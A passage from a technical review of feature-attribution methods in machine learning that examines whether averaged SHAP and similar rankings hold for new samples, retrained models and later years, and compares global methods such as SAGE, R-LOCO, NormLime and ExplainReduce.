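SHAP describes the model correctly here. Trees that split on the ID also use it for new passengers, so it changes those predictions without improving them. Suppose the ID moves everyone's predicted probability of survival by 0.1. The trees learned to move it towards the right answer for training passengers, but the direction is random for new passengers. The mean absolute attribution is 0.1 for both groups.

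To fix this, Loecher multiplies each SHAP value by the outcome, coded as 1 for survivors and 0 for everyone else, and then averages the results without taking absolute values. If half the passengers survive, the ID in this example scores 0.05 on training samples and about 0 on new ones. On the real data, the weighting removed the ID's score for out-of-bag samples.

A deletion curve based on the model's output has the same problem. Deleting the ID changes the output for new passengers, so the ID looks important, but a curve based on accuracy would show that deleting it doesn't reduce accuracy.

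Using unseen samples helps even without the weighting. Loecher simulated 1,000 samples with 50 features, five of which influenced the outcome, and measured how well each score separated those five from the other 45. SHAP had an area under the ROC curve of 0.56 on the samples each tree had trained on, barely above chance, and 0.73 on out-of-bag samples.

Madakkatel and Hyppönen (2024), in *LLpowershap*, found a clearer difference with SHAP values that divide up the model's error instead of its output. They added five random noise features to simulated data and trained models on 70% of the samples. The noise features' scores were about 1.5 to 4 times as high on training samples as on test samples, while informative features' scores showed no such difference. This fits the Titanic example, because a model's error depends on the true outcome and its output does not. Ordinary SHAP scores for noise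 might not fall as much.

The method then keeps a feature only if its scores over repeated runs are significantly higher than those of the strongest noise feature. Noise features are an easy control for any shared ranking, since the ranking gives no evidence that a real feature matters if it ranks below them.

*OTCliM* (Pierzyna, Basu and Saathof, 2025) predicts optical turbulence, the distortion of light by moving air, from weather data at 17 stations in New York State. It ranks the weather variables by mean absolute SHAP value on the training data rather than on unseen samples, for two reasons. First, SHAP explains the model's predictions, so a ranking is informative about the atmosphere only where those predictions are close to the truth, and they are usually closest on the training data. Second, researchers often train the final model on all their data, which leaves no held-out samples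 to explain.

The argument about closeness works only if the model is close to the truth for the right reasons. A forest that memorised every passenger by ID would match the training outcomes perfectly, but its attributions would provide no evidence about survival. For this reason, Caraker and colleagues explained their boosted trees on a separate set of samples.

The practical argument is stronger, but cross-validation can address it. Researchers can train several models, each without one part of the data, explain each part with the model that wasn't trained on it, and average the results. In the turbulence study, each model was trained on one year and predicted four others, so new samples were available. Those predictions were accurate, so the rankings from training samples and new samples might well have agreed, but only a comparison could confirm it.

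### Would another draw of samples give the same ranking?

A split-half test divides the samples at random, builds a ranking from each half and compares the two. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to sets of features instead of single features. Each feature is a concept, such as "harbour" or "forest", that the method can erase from a network's internal representation of an image. An explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is sufficient or necessary for the prediction.

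They take images that the network treats in the same way, such as all the trucks it recognises, and split them into two groups. In each group, they count how many images each explanation applies to and list the $K$ most frequent. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the two lists, then

$$\text{Generalizability@}K = \frac{|L_1 \cap L_2|}{|L_1 \cup L_2|}$$

The score is 1 if the lists match and 0 if they have nothing in common. For $K$ from 1 to 5, the most frequent explanations were stable in most cases, for both correct and incorrect classifications. Longer explanations scored lower, partly because two sets that differ by a single concept count as completely different.

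Canizales and colleagues argue that such overlap couldn't arise by chance because there are thousands of possible explanations. But this argument requires the two groups to be independent. One of their search methods checks the explanations found for each image on all the other images, so running it before the split would make the lists more alike.

A list can also be stable even if few of its explanations are widely shared. If one explanation applied to 10% of the images and every other to less than 1%, it would probably top both lists even though it didn't apply to the other 90% of the images. Canizales and colleagues therefore also measure coverage. In most of the cases they studied, ten or fewer explanations covered every image, meaning that at least one of them applied to each image.

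Split halves show how much a whole ranking varies, but a researcher may want to know whether one feature really ranks above another. For mean absolute attributions, a simple test divides the gap between two features by its standard error:

$$z_{jk} = \frac{\bar A_j - \bar A_k}{s_{jk}/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar A_j$ is the mean absolute attribution of feature $j$, and $s_{jk}$ is the standard deviation, across samples, of the difference between the two features' absolute scores. In the version of the toy model where each private feature contributes 13, P1 has a population average of 3.25 and S has 3, a gap of 0.25. The standard error of the gap is about $5.6/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 random samples, that is 0.56, more than twice the gap. A gap of 0.25 would need nearly 2,000 samples to be significant at the 5% level.

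This test is too lenient if we choose which features to compare after seeing the ranking. With 15,401 genes, there are about 119 million pairs, so some gaps will be large by chance. Goldwasser and Hooker discuss an earlier method by Neuhof and Benjamini that corrects for all the pairwise comparisons, but the correction makes it much harder to confirm any rank.

They instead calculate how surprising the top feature's margin would be, given that it ranked first. If the scores are equally noisy, comparing the top two this way reduces to an ordinary two-sided test. The procedure then moves down the ranking and stops at the first feature it can't confirm. With a 5% error rate, the probability that all the confirmed ranks are correct is at least 95%. Another version confirms the top $K$ features as a set and ignores their order, which is enough for someone choosing twenty genes to measure.

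The theory assumes that the scores are independent. Scores averaged over the same samples often aren't, but the tests remained valid in Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments. The tests apply to one fixed model. Explaining more samples can make that model's ranking as precise as we like, but a retrained model might still rank the inputs differently.

### Would a retrained model have the same ranking?

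An early measure of this was MeGe, short for mean generalizability, which Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, proposed for image classifiers. It measures how much a sample's explanation changes when the model trains without that sample:

1. Divide the images into five parts and train five networks, each without one of the parts.
2. Explain each image with the network that didn't train on it and with the networks that did.
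3. Keep the pairs of explanations for which both networks classified the image correctly, and measure the distance $\delta$ between them as one minus the absolute rank correlation.
4. Average the distances and convert the result to a score, $\mathrm{MeGe} = 1/(1+\bar\delta)$.

Comparing explanations of the same image avoids the problem that an object can appear in different places in different images. As a check, Fel and colleagues added noise to the networks' weights or trained the networks with wrong labels, and the scores fell as expected.

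On ImageNet, RISE scored 0.66 and the plain gradient 0.40. The gradient's score doesn't fit the stated formula, which can't give less than 0.5 when the distance is at most 1, so the order of the methods is more informative than the values. Fel and colleagues warn that methods that multiply by the input, such as Integrated Gradients, may score well simply because the input is the same for both networks.

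MeGe mixes the effects of retraining and memorisation, because the two networks differ in the rest of their training data as well as in whether they trained on the image. Comparing the MeGe score with the score for pairs of networks that both trained on the image would separate these effects. MeGe also compares individual explanations, whereas a ranking shared across samples may be more stable because averaging removes some of the noise.

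In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) measured how much shared rankings change when a model is retrained. Their models predict whether a shipment of medical supplies travels by air or by land and sea, using 47 features of 5,964 shipments. They trained each model 20 times, ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value over 100 test shipments, and compared all 190 pairs of rankings.

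Logistic regression had the most stable complete ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.917, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two models built from decision trees. But the tree models had more stable top-five lists. Their average overlaps, measured in the same way as Generalizability@K, were 0.80 and 0.76, so two lists typically shared more than four features. A basic neural network had an average overlap of 0.38, or fewer than three shared features. The order of dozens of barely relevant features can dominate a correlation over the full ranking, so measuring overlap is more useful to anyone who plans to use the top features.

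Each run also used a new split of the data and new shipments to explain, so the differences may not come from retraining alone. Explaining the same shipments with all 20 versions of a model would isolate the effect of retraining.

Repeated splits can also make a ranking look more stable than it is. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) trained random forests on 100 random selections of 80% of the samples and recorded each feature's importance. For the top ten features, the standard deviation of the importance was at most 12% of its mean on OULAD, a dataset of student results, but between 18% and 41% on a smaller dataset. Two of these selections share about 80% of their samples on average, so the importances would probably vary more between independently collected datasets.

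Caraker and colleagues use the same kind of $z$ statistic, with models in place of samples, to decide whether retraining could reverse the order of two features. They train $M$ models with different random seeds and divide the average gap between the features by $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gap across models. They call a pair unstable if the result is below 1.96.

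Passing this test supports a pair's order averaged over models, but it doesn't mean that a single model's ranking is reliable. With 25 models, a pair passes if its average gap is at least $0.39\sigma$. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, a pair at that threshold is reversed in about 35% of individual models. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the true average gap. For a true gap of $0.39\sigma$, that is 18 models, which leaves about a 5% chance that the averaged order is wrong.

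### Deleting top-ranked features from new samples

Balfaqih and Arief also ran a deletion test that used the same feature order for all samples. Replacing each model's top five features with their training means throughout the test data changed the predicted probability of air transport by 18.3 percentage points on average, while replacing five random features changed it by 4.7 points. When they drew the replacements from the values in the training data, the changes were 19.3 and 5.9 points. With these replacements, the SHAP ranking beat each of 20 random orders in all 120 combinations of model and training run.

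The ranking came from only about 8% of the test shipments, so the result is good evidence that the ranking holds for other shipments of the same kind. The result isn't evidence about overfitting, because none of the test shipments were training samples. Random order is also a weak baseline. Of the 47 features, 38 indicate the destination country, and 14 of those countries received fewer than 20 shipments each, so a ranking by how often each feature is active might also beat random order easily.

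Shabanian, Pouladi and colleagues (2025), in *Paired-Sample and Pathway-Anchored MLOps Framework for Robust Transcriptomic Machine Learning*, derived a ranking from training and tested it on held-out patients. They trained random forests to predict which of two mutated genes was driving a breast tumour and, in a second dataset, whether a person infected with a cold virus had symptoms. They ranked genes or groups of genes by how much each had improved the trees' fit during training, then deleted the top 20 from the training, validation and test data and trained a new forest with the same settings.

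Accuracy fell by about 25% without the top 20 features. Every sample lost the same features, so the pattern of missing features couldn't reveal a sample's class. The result suggests that the top 20 contained information that the remaining features couldn't fully replace, even for new patients. Forests trained on the top 20 alone did better than those trained without them, but worse than those trained on all features.

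However, the study had only 42 breast cancer patients, nine of them in the test set, so a fall of 25% there corresponds to about two patients. Removing 20 random features for comparison would also show how much of the fall depended on the ranking. In the much larger breast datasets that Bontonou and colleagues used, even the lowest-ranked genes were enough for an accurate model.

### When the next year is different

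A random split of one dataset can't test what happens when conditions change. For example, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports that, in data from elite leagues, rank correlations between training runs averaged 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network, but it found limited transfer to university football.

Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026), in *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable*, tested changes over time using maize trials from about 270 combinations of year and location. They described each combination by 16 environmental features, such as heat and water availability during particular growth stages. They used these features to explain average yield and the genotype-by-environment interaction, which is how the effect of a plant's genes on yield depends on its surroundings. They measured the interaction as the slope of yield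 along the main axis of genetic variation.

Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi represent an explanation as a list of 16 positive or negative numbers. A linear regression determines the signs, and SHAP values from a tree-based model adjust the sizes. They built one list from five years of data and another from the following year, then compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

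For average yield, the median alignment over five test years was 0.83. For the interaction, it was only 0.30. To see whether noise in the explanations could be responsible, they also resampled the data within the same period and compared the resulting explanations of the interaction:

| Test year | Agreement within the same period | Alignment with the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.87–0.95 | 0.01 |
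| 2021 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.36 |
| 2022 | 0.87–0.91 | 0.30 |
| 2023 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.18 |

An explanation can therefore be highly reproducible in the data that produced it and almost useless for the following year. When Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi divided the trials at random, regardless of year, the alignment for the interaction was 0.51 instead of 0.30, so an ordinary held-out test would have overstated how well the explanation carries over to a new year.

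Explanations of interactions sometimes carry over to new samples, but a researcher can't assume that they will. In 2019, the alignment for the interaction was 0.82, although the interaction was harder to measure that year than in 2020. For grain moisture instead of yield, the median alignment was 0.91 for the average and 0.86 for the interaction.

The cause of the failures is less clear. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi fit new models to each period, so the failures may reflect retraining and sampling error as well as a real change in conditions. Each year has fewer than 30 locations on average, very few for estimating the role of 16 correlated features. If the resampling mostly reused the same locations, it would understate the sampling error.

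Even the successful explanations of average yield held up less well as rankings. Before analysing 2024, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi predicted an alignment of 0.831, and they found 0.811. But when they ranked the features by absolute importance, the correlation between the two periods was only 0.39, and the top-five lists shared three features. Two random lists of five out of 16 would share at least three about 14% of the time. For the interaction, the correlation was −0.70 and the top-five lists shared no features. Cosine similarity can be high even when the order of the features has changed considerably, because matching signs raise it.

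### Can attributions support conclusions far from the training data?

*EIS IV A Spotlight on Feature Attribution Saliency*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that attributions only show which features a model attends to in individual inputs, so they can't help us understand how it will behave on inputs very unlike those we have examined. The post adds that we could learn the same things by looking at how the model handles test examples. It acknowledges one useful application, in which attributions helped people construct inputs that fooled a language classifier.

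The freight results are evidence against a broad version of this objection. A ranking built from 100 shipments identified features that affected predictions for more than a thousand others, so averaged attributions can support conclusions beyond the inputs they came from. These deletion tests don't show whether averaged attributions do this better than a simple inspection of test examples.

The objection that rankings from training samples may not hold for new samples is much stronger when the new inputs differ more from the training data. The maize explanations often failed after a single year, and a change of year is milder than a new country or a deliberate attack. Averaging more samples from the old population can't help, because it doesn't contain the relevant inputs. A feature that never varied in the training data may get a score of zero and still have a large effect once it starts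 to vary.

However, the objection applies only to reusing an old ranking. Attributions of a model's output don't require labels, so once a researcher has inputs from the new population, they can compute a new ranking for the same model and compare it with the old one before relying on the old one. This check isn't possible for a population from which no samples exist yet.

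## Which methods look for shared inputs directly?

Okeson and colleagues call averages of absolute attributions "makeshift" global explanations, because attribution methods were designed for single predictions. Averaging is also slow on large datasets, and Mor and colleagues set out to reduce the time it takes. The alternatives score features on the whole dataset at once, average only over similar samples, use a different average, or search for a set of features without averaging attributions.

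### Scoring features by the model's error

Permutation importance, mentioned earlier, needs only a trained model and labelled samples. A feature's score is the rise in the model's error when we shuffle its column:

$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(X^{(j)}), Y\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(X), Y\big)\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the true outcome, $\ell$ is a loss such as the squared error, and $X^{(j)}$ is the data with column $j$ shuffled. Each feature gets one score, which takes one pass through the data to compute, or a few passes to reduce noise.

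Shuffling one column leaves all the others in place, so the score misses what a feature contributes when others are absent. SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced, considers every subset of features instead. With $v_T(x)$ as the model's average output when it knows only the features in $T$, the value of a subset is

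$$w(T) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(v_\emptyset, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(v_T(X), Y)\big]$$

This is how much knowing the features in $T$ reduces the error compared with always giving the mean prediction. SAGE uses the Shapley rule to divide $w(D)$, the reduction from knowing every feature, among the features. Each feature's score equals its SHAP value for the loss, instead of the output, averaged over samples. The average can keep the signs of these values because a positive value always means that the feature reduced the error.

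For example, suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The outcome is $x_1$, but an overfitted model outputs $x_1 + x_2$. Mean absolute SHAP gives both features a score of 1 because both change the output equally. With squared error, permutation importance gives 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, because shuffling $x_2$ doesn't change the expected error. SAGE gives 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. Only SAGE's negative score shows that $x_2$ makes the predictions worse.

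A score for the whole dataset can still be high because of a few samples. Suppose a model correctly predicts the sum of two independent features. The first is −1 or 1 in every sample, while the second is −20 or 20 in 1% of samples and 0 in the rest. Mean absolute SHAP gives them 1 and 0.2, so the first feature ranks higher. SAGE with squared error gives them 1 and 4, so the second ranks higher, because squaring gives more weight to large effects. In the toy model with the shared feature S, SAGE gives every feature zero, because the output is always 8 and the mean prediction is therefore perfect.

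Covert and colleagues tested SAGE by training new models on thousands of random subsets of features. For each dataset, they measured the correlation between the models' performance and the total importance of the features they used. SAGE was best or nearly best on all five datasets, but barely ahead of permutation importance. The correlations for SAGE and permutation importance were 0.994 and 0.992 on a bank marketing dataset, 0.861 and 0.858 on breast cancer subtypes, and 0.487 and 0.486 on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits.

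Covert and colleagues also retrained models on the highest- and lowest-ranked MNIST pixels. SAGE was best at finding useful pixels, while training a separate model on each pixel was best at finding useless ones. These experiments don't show that SAGE is better than averaging absolute SHAP values, because they didn't include that method. The same test data was also used to compute the scores and measure performance, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

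SAGE draws a random sample, reveals its features to the model in random order, and credits each feature with the drop in loss when it is revealed. Averaging these credits over many random samples gave the same scores as explaining every sample separately, with 100 to 10,000 times fewer runs of the model. Part of this reduction comes from the fact that SAGE doesn't need an accurate explanation of any single sample.

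Both methods give redundant inputs lower scores. Suppose the outcome is −1 or 1, and a model predicts it perfectly by averaging ten inputs that are each a copy of it. Shuffling one copy raises the squared error by only 0.02, but shuffling all ten together raises it by 2. SAGE gives each copy 0.1. If the model used only one copy, SAGE as usually computed would give that copy all the credit, and a reader couldn't tell from the scores that any of the other nine could replace it.

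### Averaging within regions

The class rankings of genes described earlier average over groups that the labels define. R-LOCO, from Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, finds the groups from the data. Amoukou and Brunel developed it because they think SHAP and LIME credit features that play no part in a prediction. Their main example is a switch with six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

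$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0 \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

When $x_6$ is negative, the model's output does not depend on $x_3$, but SHAP still gives $x_3$ a score of $x_3/4$, because some orders reveal $x_3$ before $x_6$. This score is correct as a comparison with the average prediction, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which features the model used for this sample. LIME's scores also depend on the size of the neighbourhood it samples around the input. On a credit dataset, halving the neighbourhood's width changed the sign of 20% of the scores.

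R-LOCO has five steps:

1. Train one model on all the features, and another without each feature in turn.
2. For each sample, list how much the error rises when each feature is missing.
3. Cluster the samples that have similar lists.
4. Average the lists within each cluster to get one ranking per region.
5. Assign each new sample to the cluster whose members have the most similar inputs, and use that region's ranking.

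For the switch model with squared error, the average lists are $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0, 0, 0, \tfrac13)$ when $x_6$ is negative and $(0, 0, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0, \tfrac13)$ when it is positive. Only $x_6$ matters in both regions, so comparing the lists identifies it as the shared input. Averaging over the whole dataset also works here, since it gives 1/3 to $x_6$ and 1/6 to each of $x_1$ to $x_4$. As in the earlier example, mean absolute SHAP underrates $x_6$, giving it about 0.23 and each of $x_1$ to $x_4$ 0.25.

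Amoukou and Brunel measured how often each method's top-ranked features were the ones the model used for that sample, in this model and two harder ones:

| | Linear switch | Nonlinear switch | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Leaving out features, whole dataset | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

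The comparison excludes the switches, which are the most widely shared inputs, so it tests individual explanations and not the search for shared features. SHAP's score of 41% on the linear switch is also surprisingly low. When $x_6$ is negative, the exact SHAP values are three-quarters of the feature's value for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a quarter for $x_3$ and $x_4$. Ranking features by the size of their SHAP values should therefore find the right ones about 80% of the time.

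On a diabetes dataset, setting the top-ranked features to zero hurt the model's performance more when R-LOCO ranked them than when any other method did. On California housing data, R-LOCO was best for the top three features, and another regional method was slightly better after that. Clustering SHAP values and averaging them within clusters did no better than ordinary SHAP.

R-LOCO took 34 seconds on the housing data, compared with 21 for SHAP, but nearly all of R-LOCO's time was spent on training, so it would be faster than SHAP for a large number of new samples. It must train a model without each feature, which is impractical for 15,401 genes. Like ROAR, R-LOCO can't detect a feature that others can replace, so every gene in a redundant group could score zero. If the output is $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ when it is negative, both features get the same squared-error score in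 any given sample, so clustering the lists can't separate the two regions. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding signed changes in the output to the lists.

### Grouping the explanations themselves

*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) introduces Global Attribution Mapping, which starts from existing attributions. The method takes their absolute values, scales each sample's scores to sum to 1, and measures how much the feature rankings differ between each pair of samples. It then divides the samples into $K$ groups and represents each group by the attributions of its most central sample. The output is $K$ feature rankings and the number of samples each one describes.

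In a test with two artificial groups of samples, one depending on feature A and the other on B, the method recovered both feature rankings. When A mattered for 75% of samples, the method put 72% in the group for A. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, it found three groups. Spore colour ranked first for 54% of the samples and odour for the rest, but on average eight of the top ten features were the same in all three groups. Features that rank high in every group are good candidates for shared inputs.

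The distance between two samples has a serious weakness, however. One version is

$$\sum_j a_j b_j\,(r_j - s_j)^2$$

where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are feature $j$'s scaled scores in the two samples, and $r_j$ and $s_j$ are its ranks. A feature that scores zero in either sample adds nothing, so two samples that depend on entirely different features have a distance of zero. In the toy model, all four samples would count as identical, even though each has a different top feature. Real attributions are rarely exactly zero, but the same problem could make sparse explanations look too similar.

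Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation, since 9,853 tumour samples form about 49 million pairs. Redundant inputs can create misleading groups, because the model may seem to rely on different evidence for two samples when it is only using different copies of the same information.

*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) introduces a method of the same name that works with local models instead of scores. A local model is a simple function, usually linear, that approximates the original model near one sample. ExplainReduce generates about 500 local models and calculates how well each one predicts the original model's output for every sample. It then builds a small set by adding one local model at a time. At each step, it adds the one that most reduces the average error, where each sample's error comes from the local model in the set that best predicts the original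 model's output for it.

This greedy procedure achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction in error, because each added model helps less as the set grows. On several of the 12 datasets, five local models predicted the original model's output on new samples about as well as all 500, or better. For each new sample, the method used the local model assigned to the most similar training sample.

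On the Adult income data, a single linear model for the whole dataset was more accurate on new samples than all the local models together, but it was accurate enough for only about 60% of the data. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) found a similar trade-off with an exact optimisation method. On a task with several classes, the explanations it selected agreed with the original model 90% of the time but covered only 40–50% of the samples. Existing global explanations covered every sample and agreed with the model 70% of the time.

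ExplainReduce selects local models, not features, and each of the five selected models may use every feature. A feature with a large coefficient in all five is probably widely shared. But when features are redundant, local models with very different coefficients can make the same predictions, so a feature with a small coefficient may still be informative.

### Changing the average

NormLime, from Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, combines LIME scores from many samples with a different formula:

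$$S_j = \frac{1}{|E_j|}\sum_{i \in E_j} \frac{A_{ij}^2}{\sum_k |A_{ik}|}$$

where $E_j$ is the set of samples in which feature $j$ has a non-zero score. The formula averages each feature's absolute score only over those samples, after multiplying it by the feature's share of the sample's total. A class version averages over the samples that the model assigns to one class. The calculation itself is cheap once the explanations exist.

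NormLime, like the earlier formula that averaged only over non-zero scores, favours features that are strong where they appear. In the toy model it ranks S last, with a score of 1.125 compared to 3.125 for each private feature. If several features carry the same information and LIME splits the credit between them, NormLime ranks them all too low, as a plain average would.

Ahern and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked MNIST pixels and retrained the network. Removing the half that NormLime ranked lowest didn't increase the error, but SHAP did equally well, and SHAP and LIME both did better when 60% or more of the pixels were removed. NormLime did better on the outputs of one of the network's internal layers, where removing 80% of the features didn't increase the error. In a survey of 83 people, NormLime's pictures of what distinguishes each digit got 939 of 1,660 votes, more than the three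 alternatives combined. The survey shows that the pictures made sense to people, but not that the network relied on those pixels.

The best formula can depend on the task. Van der Linden and colleagues found that one formula did best with two classes and a different one did best with twenty. A researcher who tries several formulas should therefore choose one using one group of samples and test it on another.

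Besides the channels discussed earlier, *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* selected time points from five sound datasets, again keeping only those that ranked high by both the signed mean and the mean absolute attribution. It cut each ranking where the scores levelled off. The attributions came from training samples, and the study tested retrained classifiers on separate recordings. With its most accurate configuration, the average results over the classifiers that could run on the full data were:

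| Dataset | Time points kept | Accuracy, all points | Accuracy, selected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell whale calls | 30% | 86.6% | 84.6% |
| Mosquitoes | 10% | 83.9% | 77.2% |
| Right whale calls | 40% | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Whale sounds | 10% | 68.5% | 66.9% |
| City sounds | 10% | 77.3% | 65.5% |

The selection removed 80% of the time points on average, but the loss in accuracy ranged from nothing to almost 12 percentage points. Selecting the same time points for every recording works only if the useful sounds occur at similar times, which seems less likely for city noise than for recordings centred on a whale call. The effect of selecting channels also varied, which the average does not show. With the same configuration, one classifier's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 68.3% on exercise data, while another's fell from 67.7% to 59.8% on brain recordings.

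Selection can save a lot of time. One classifier took 279 minutes to train on the full mosquito data and 13 minutes with selection, including the time to compute attributions. But for the city sounds, selecting time points with SHAP was so slow that the fastest classifier took almost five times as long overall as it did on the full data. When features are redundant, this method may keep several copies, because it scores each feature separately without checking whether it adds anything to the others.

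### Searching for one fixed set

We can also search directly for a set of $k$ features that preserves the model's predictions across the training samples:

$$\min_{|T|=k}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|f(x_i) - f(x_{i,T},\, r_{\bar T})\big|$$

The method takes the model, the training samples and the replacement values $r$, and returns a single set $T$. It could also use a different objective, such as the share of samples whose predicted class stays the same. That objective is closer to what people mean by a shared set, because a few samples with large errors can't dominate it.

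Greedy removal starts with all $d$ features, tries removing each one, permanently removes the one whose removal does the least damage, and repeats. This takes up to $d(d+1)/2$ passes through the data, which is 5,460 for the income dataset with 104 columns but about 119 million for 15,401 genes. The time series study skipped a related method, recursive feature elimination, because of how much computation it requires.

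Removing the least important 10% of features in each round would reduce the gene search to about 154,000 passes. But removing redundant features in batches is risky. If two genes are copies and the model needs only one of them, removing either alone does no damage, so the search could discard both in the same round. Removing them one at a time avoids this, because the second gene becomes necessary once the first is gone.

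Greedy removal has no guarantee like the one for ExplainReduce, because features can be useful only in combination. In the earlier example, feature C adds 2 to the output, while A and B add 5 together and nothing separately. Greedy removal correctly keeps A and B as the best pair, but when it then cuts down to one feature, it can only keep A or B, although C would be better.

A learned mask usually takes less compute when there are many features. It gives each feature one number $m_j$ between 0 and 1, shared by all samples, and replaces $x_j$ with $m_j x_j + (1-m_j) r_j$. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to preserve the predictions, with a penalty on their sum that pushes most of them towards zero. Each step takes about as much compute as a training step for the model. However, a mask of 0.5 only partly removes a feature, so a set that works during the search may fail once the researcher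 rounds the numbers to 0 or 1. The search can also get stuck, as the learned selection in the language model benchmark apparently did.

Any such search can overfit. There are about $10^{65}$ ways to choose 20 genes from 15,401, so some sets will look good on the training samples by luck. For example, suppose 1,000 unrelated sets each preserve 80% of predictions in the population. If we test them on 100 samples, the best will appear to preserve about 92%, but it will preserve only 80% on new samples. The final test therefore needs samples that were not used to choose the set or its size, and random sets of the same size for comparison.

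A set that passes this test may not be the only one that works. To look for alternatives, we can exclude its features and search again. If the second search finds a different set that works equally well, neither set is necessary. If it finds none, the first set may be necessary, or the search may have missed an alternative.

Which of these methods to use depends on what the researcher wants to know. The column-shuffling algorithm described earlier is more suitable than any of them for discarding a single feature from a model.

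| Question | Method | Main cost | Problem with redundant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model's accuracy depend on this feature? | Permutation importance | One or more passes through the data per feature | Copies can all score low |
| How much does each feature reduce the model's error? | SAGE | Many model runs with random subsets | Copies share the credit, or one gets it all |
| Which features help predict the outcome in each region? | R-LOCO | One extra model per feature | Copies can all score zero |
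| Do groups of samples have different rankings? | Global Attribution Mapping | Comparing every pair of samples | Using different copies can look like using different evidence |
| Can a few simple models imitate the original? | ExplainReduce | Fitting several hundred local models | Very different coefficients can fit equally well |
| Which features are strong where they appear? | NormLime | Explaining many samples | Splitting the credit lowers every copy's score |
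| Which channels or time points should a new classifier use? | Signed and absolute averages together | Explaining some training samples, then retraining | The selection can contain several copies |
| Does one fixed set preserve most predictions? | Greedy removal or a learned mask, with a held-out test | Up to $d(d+1)/2$ passes, or training a mask | The search finds one adequate set and not the alternatives |
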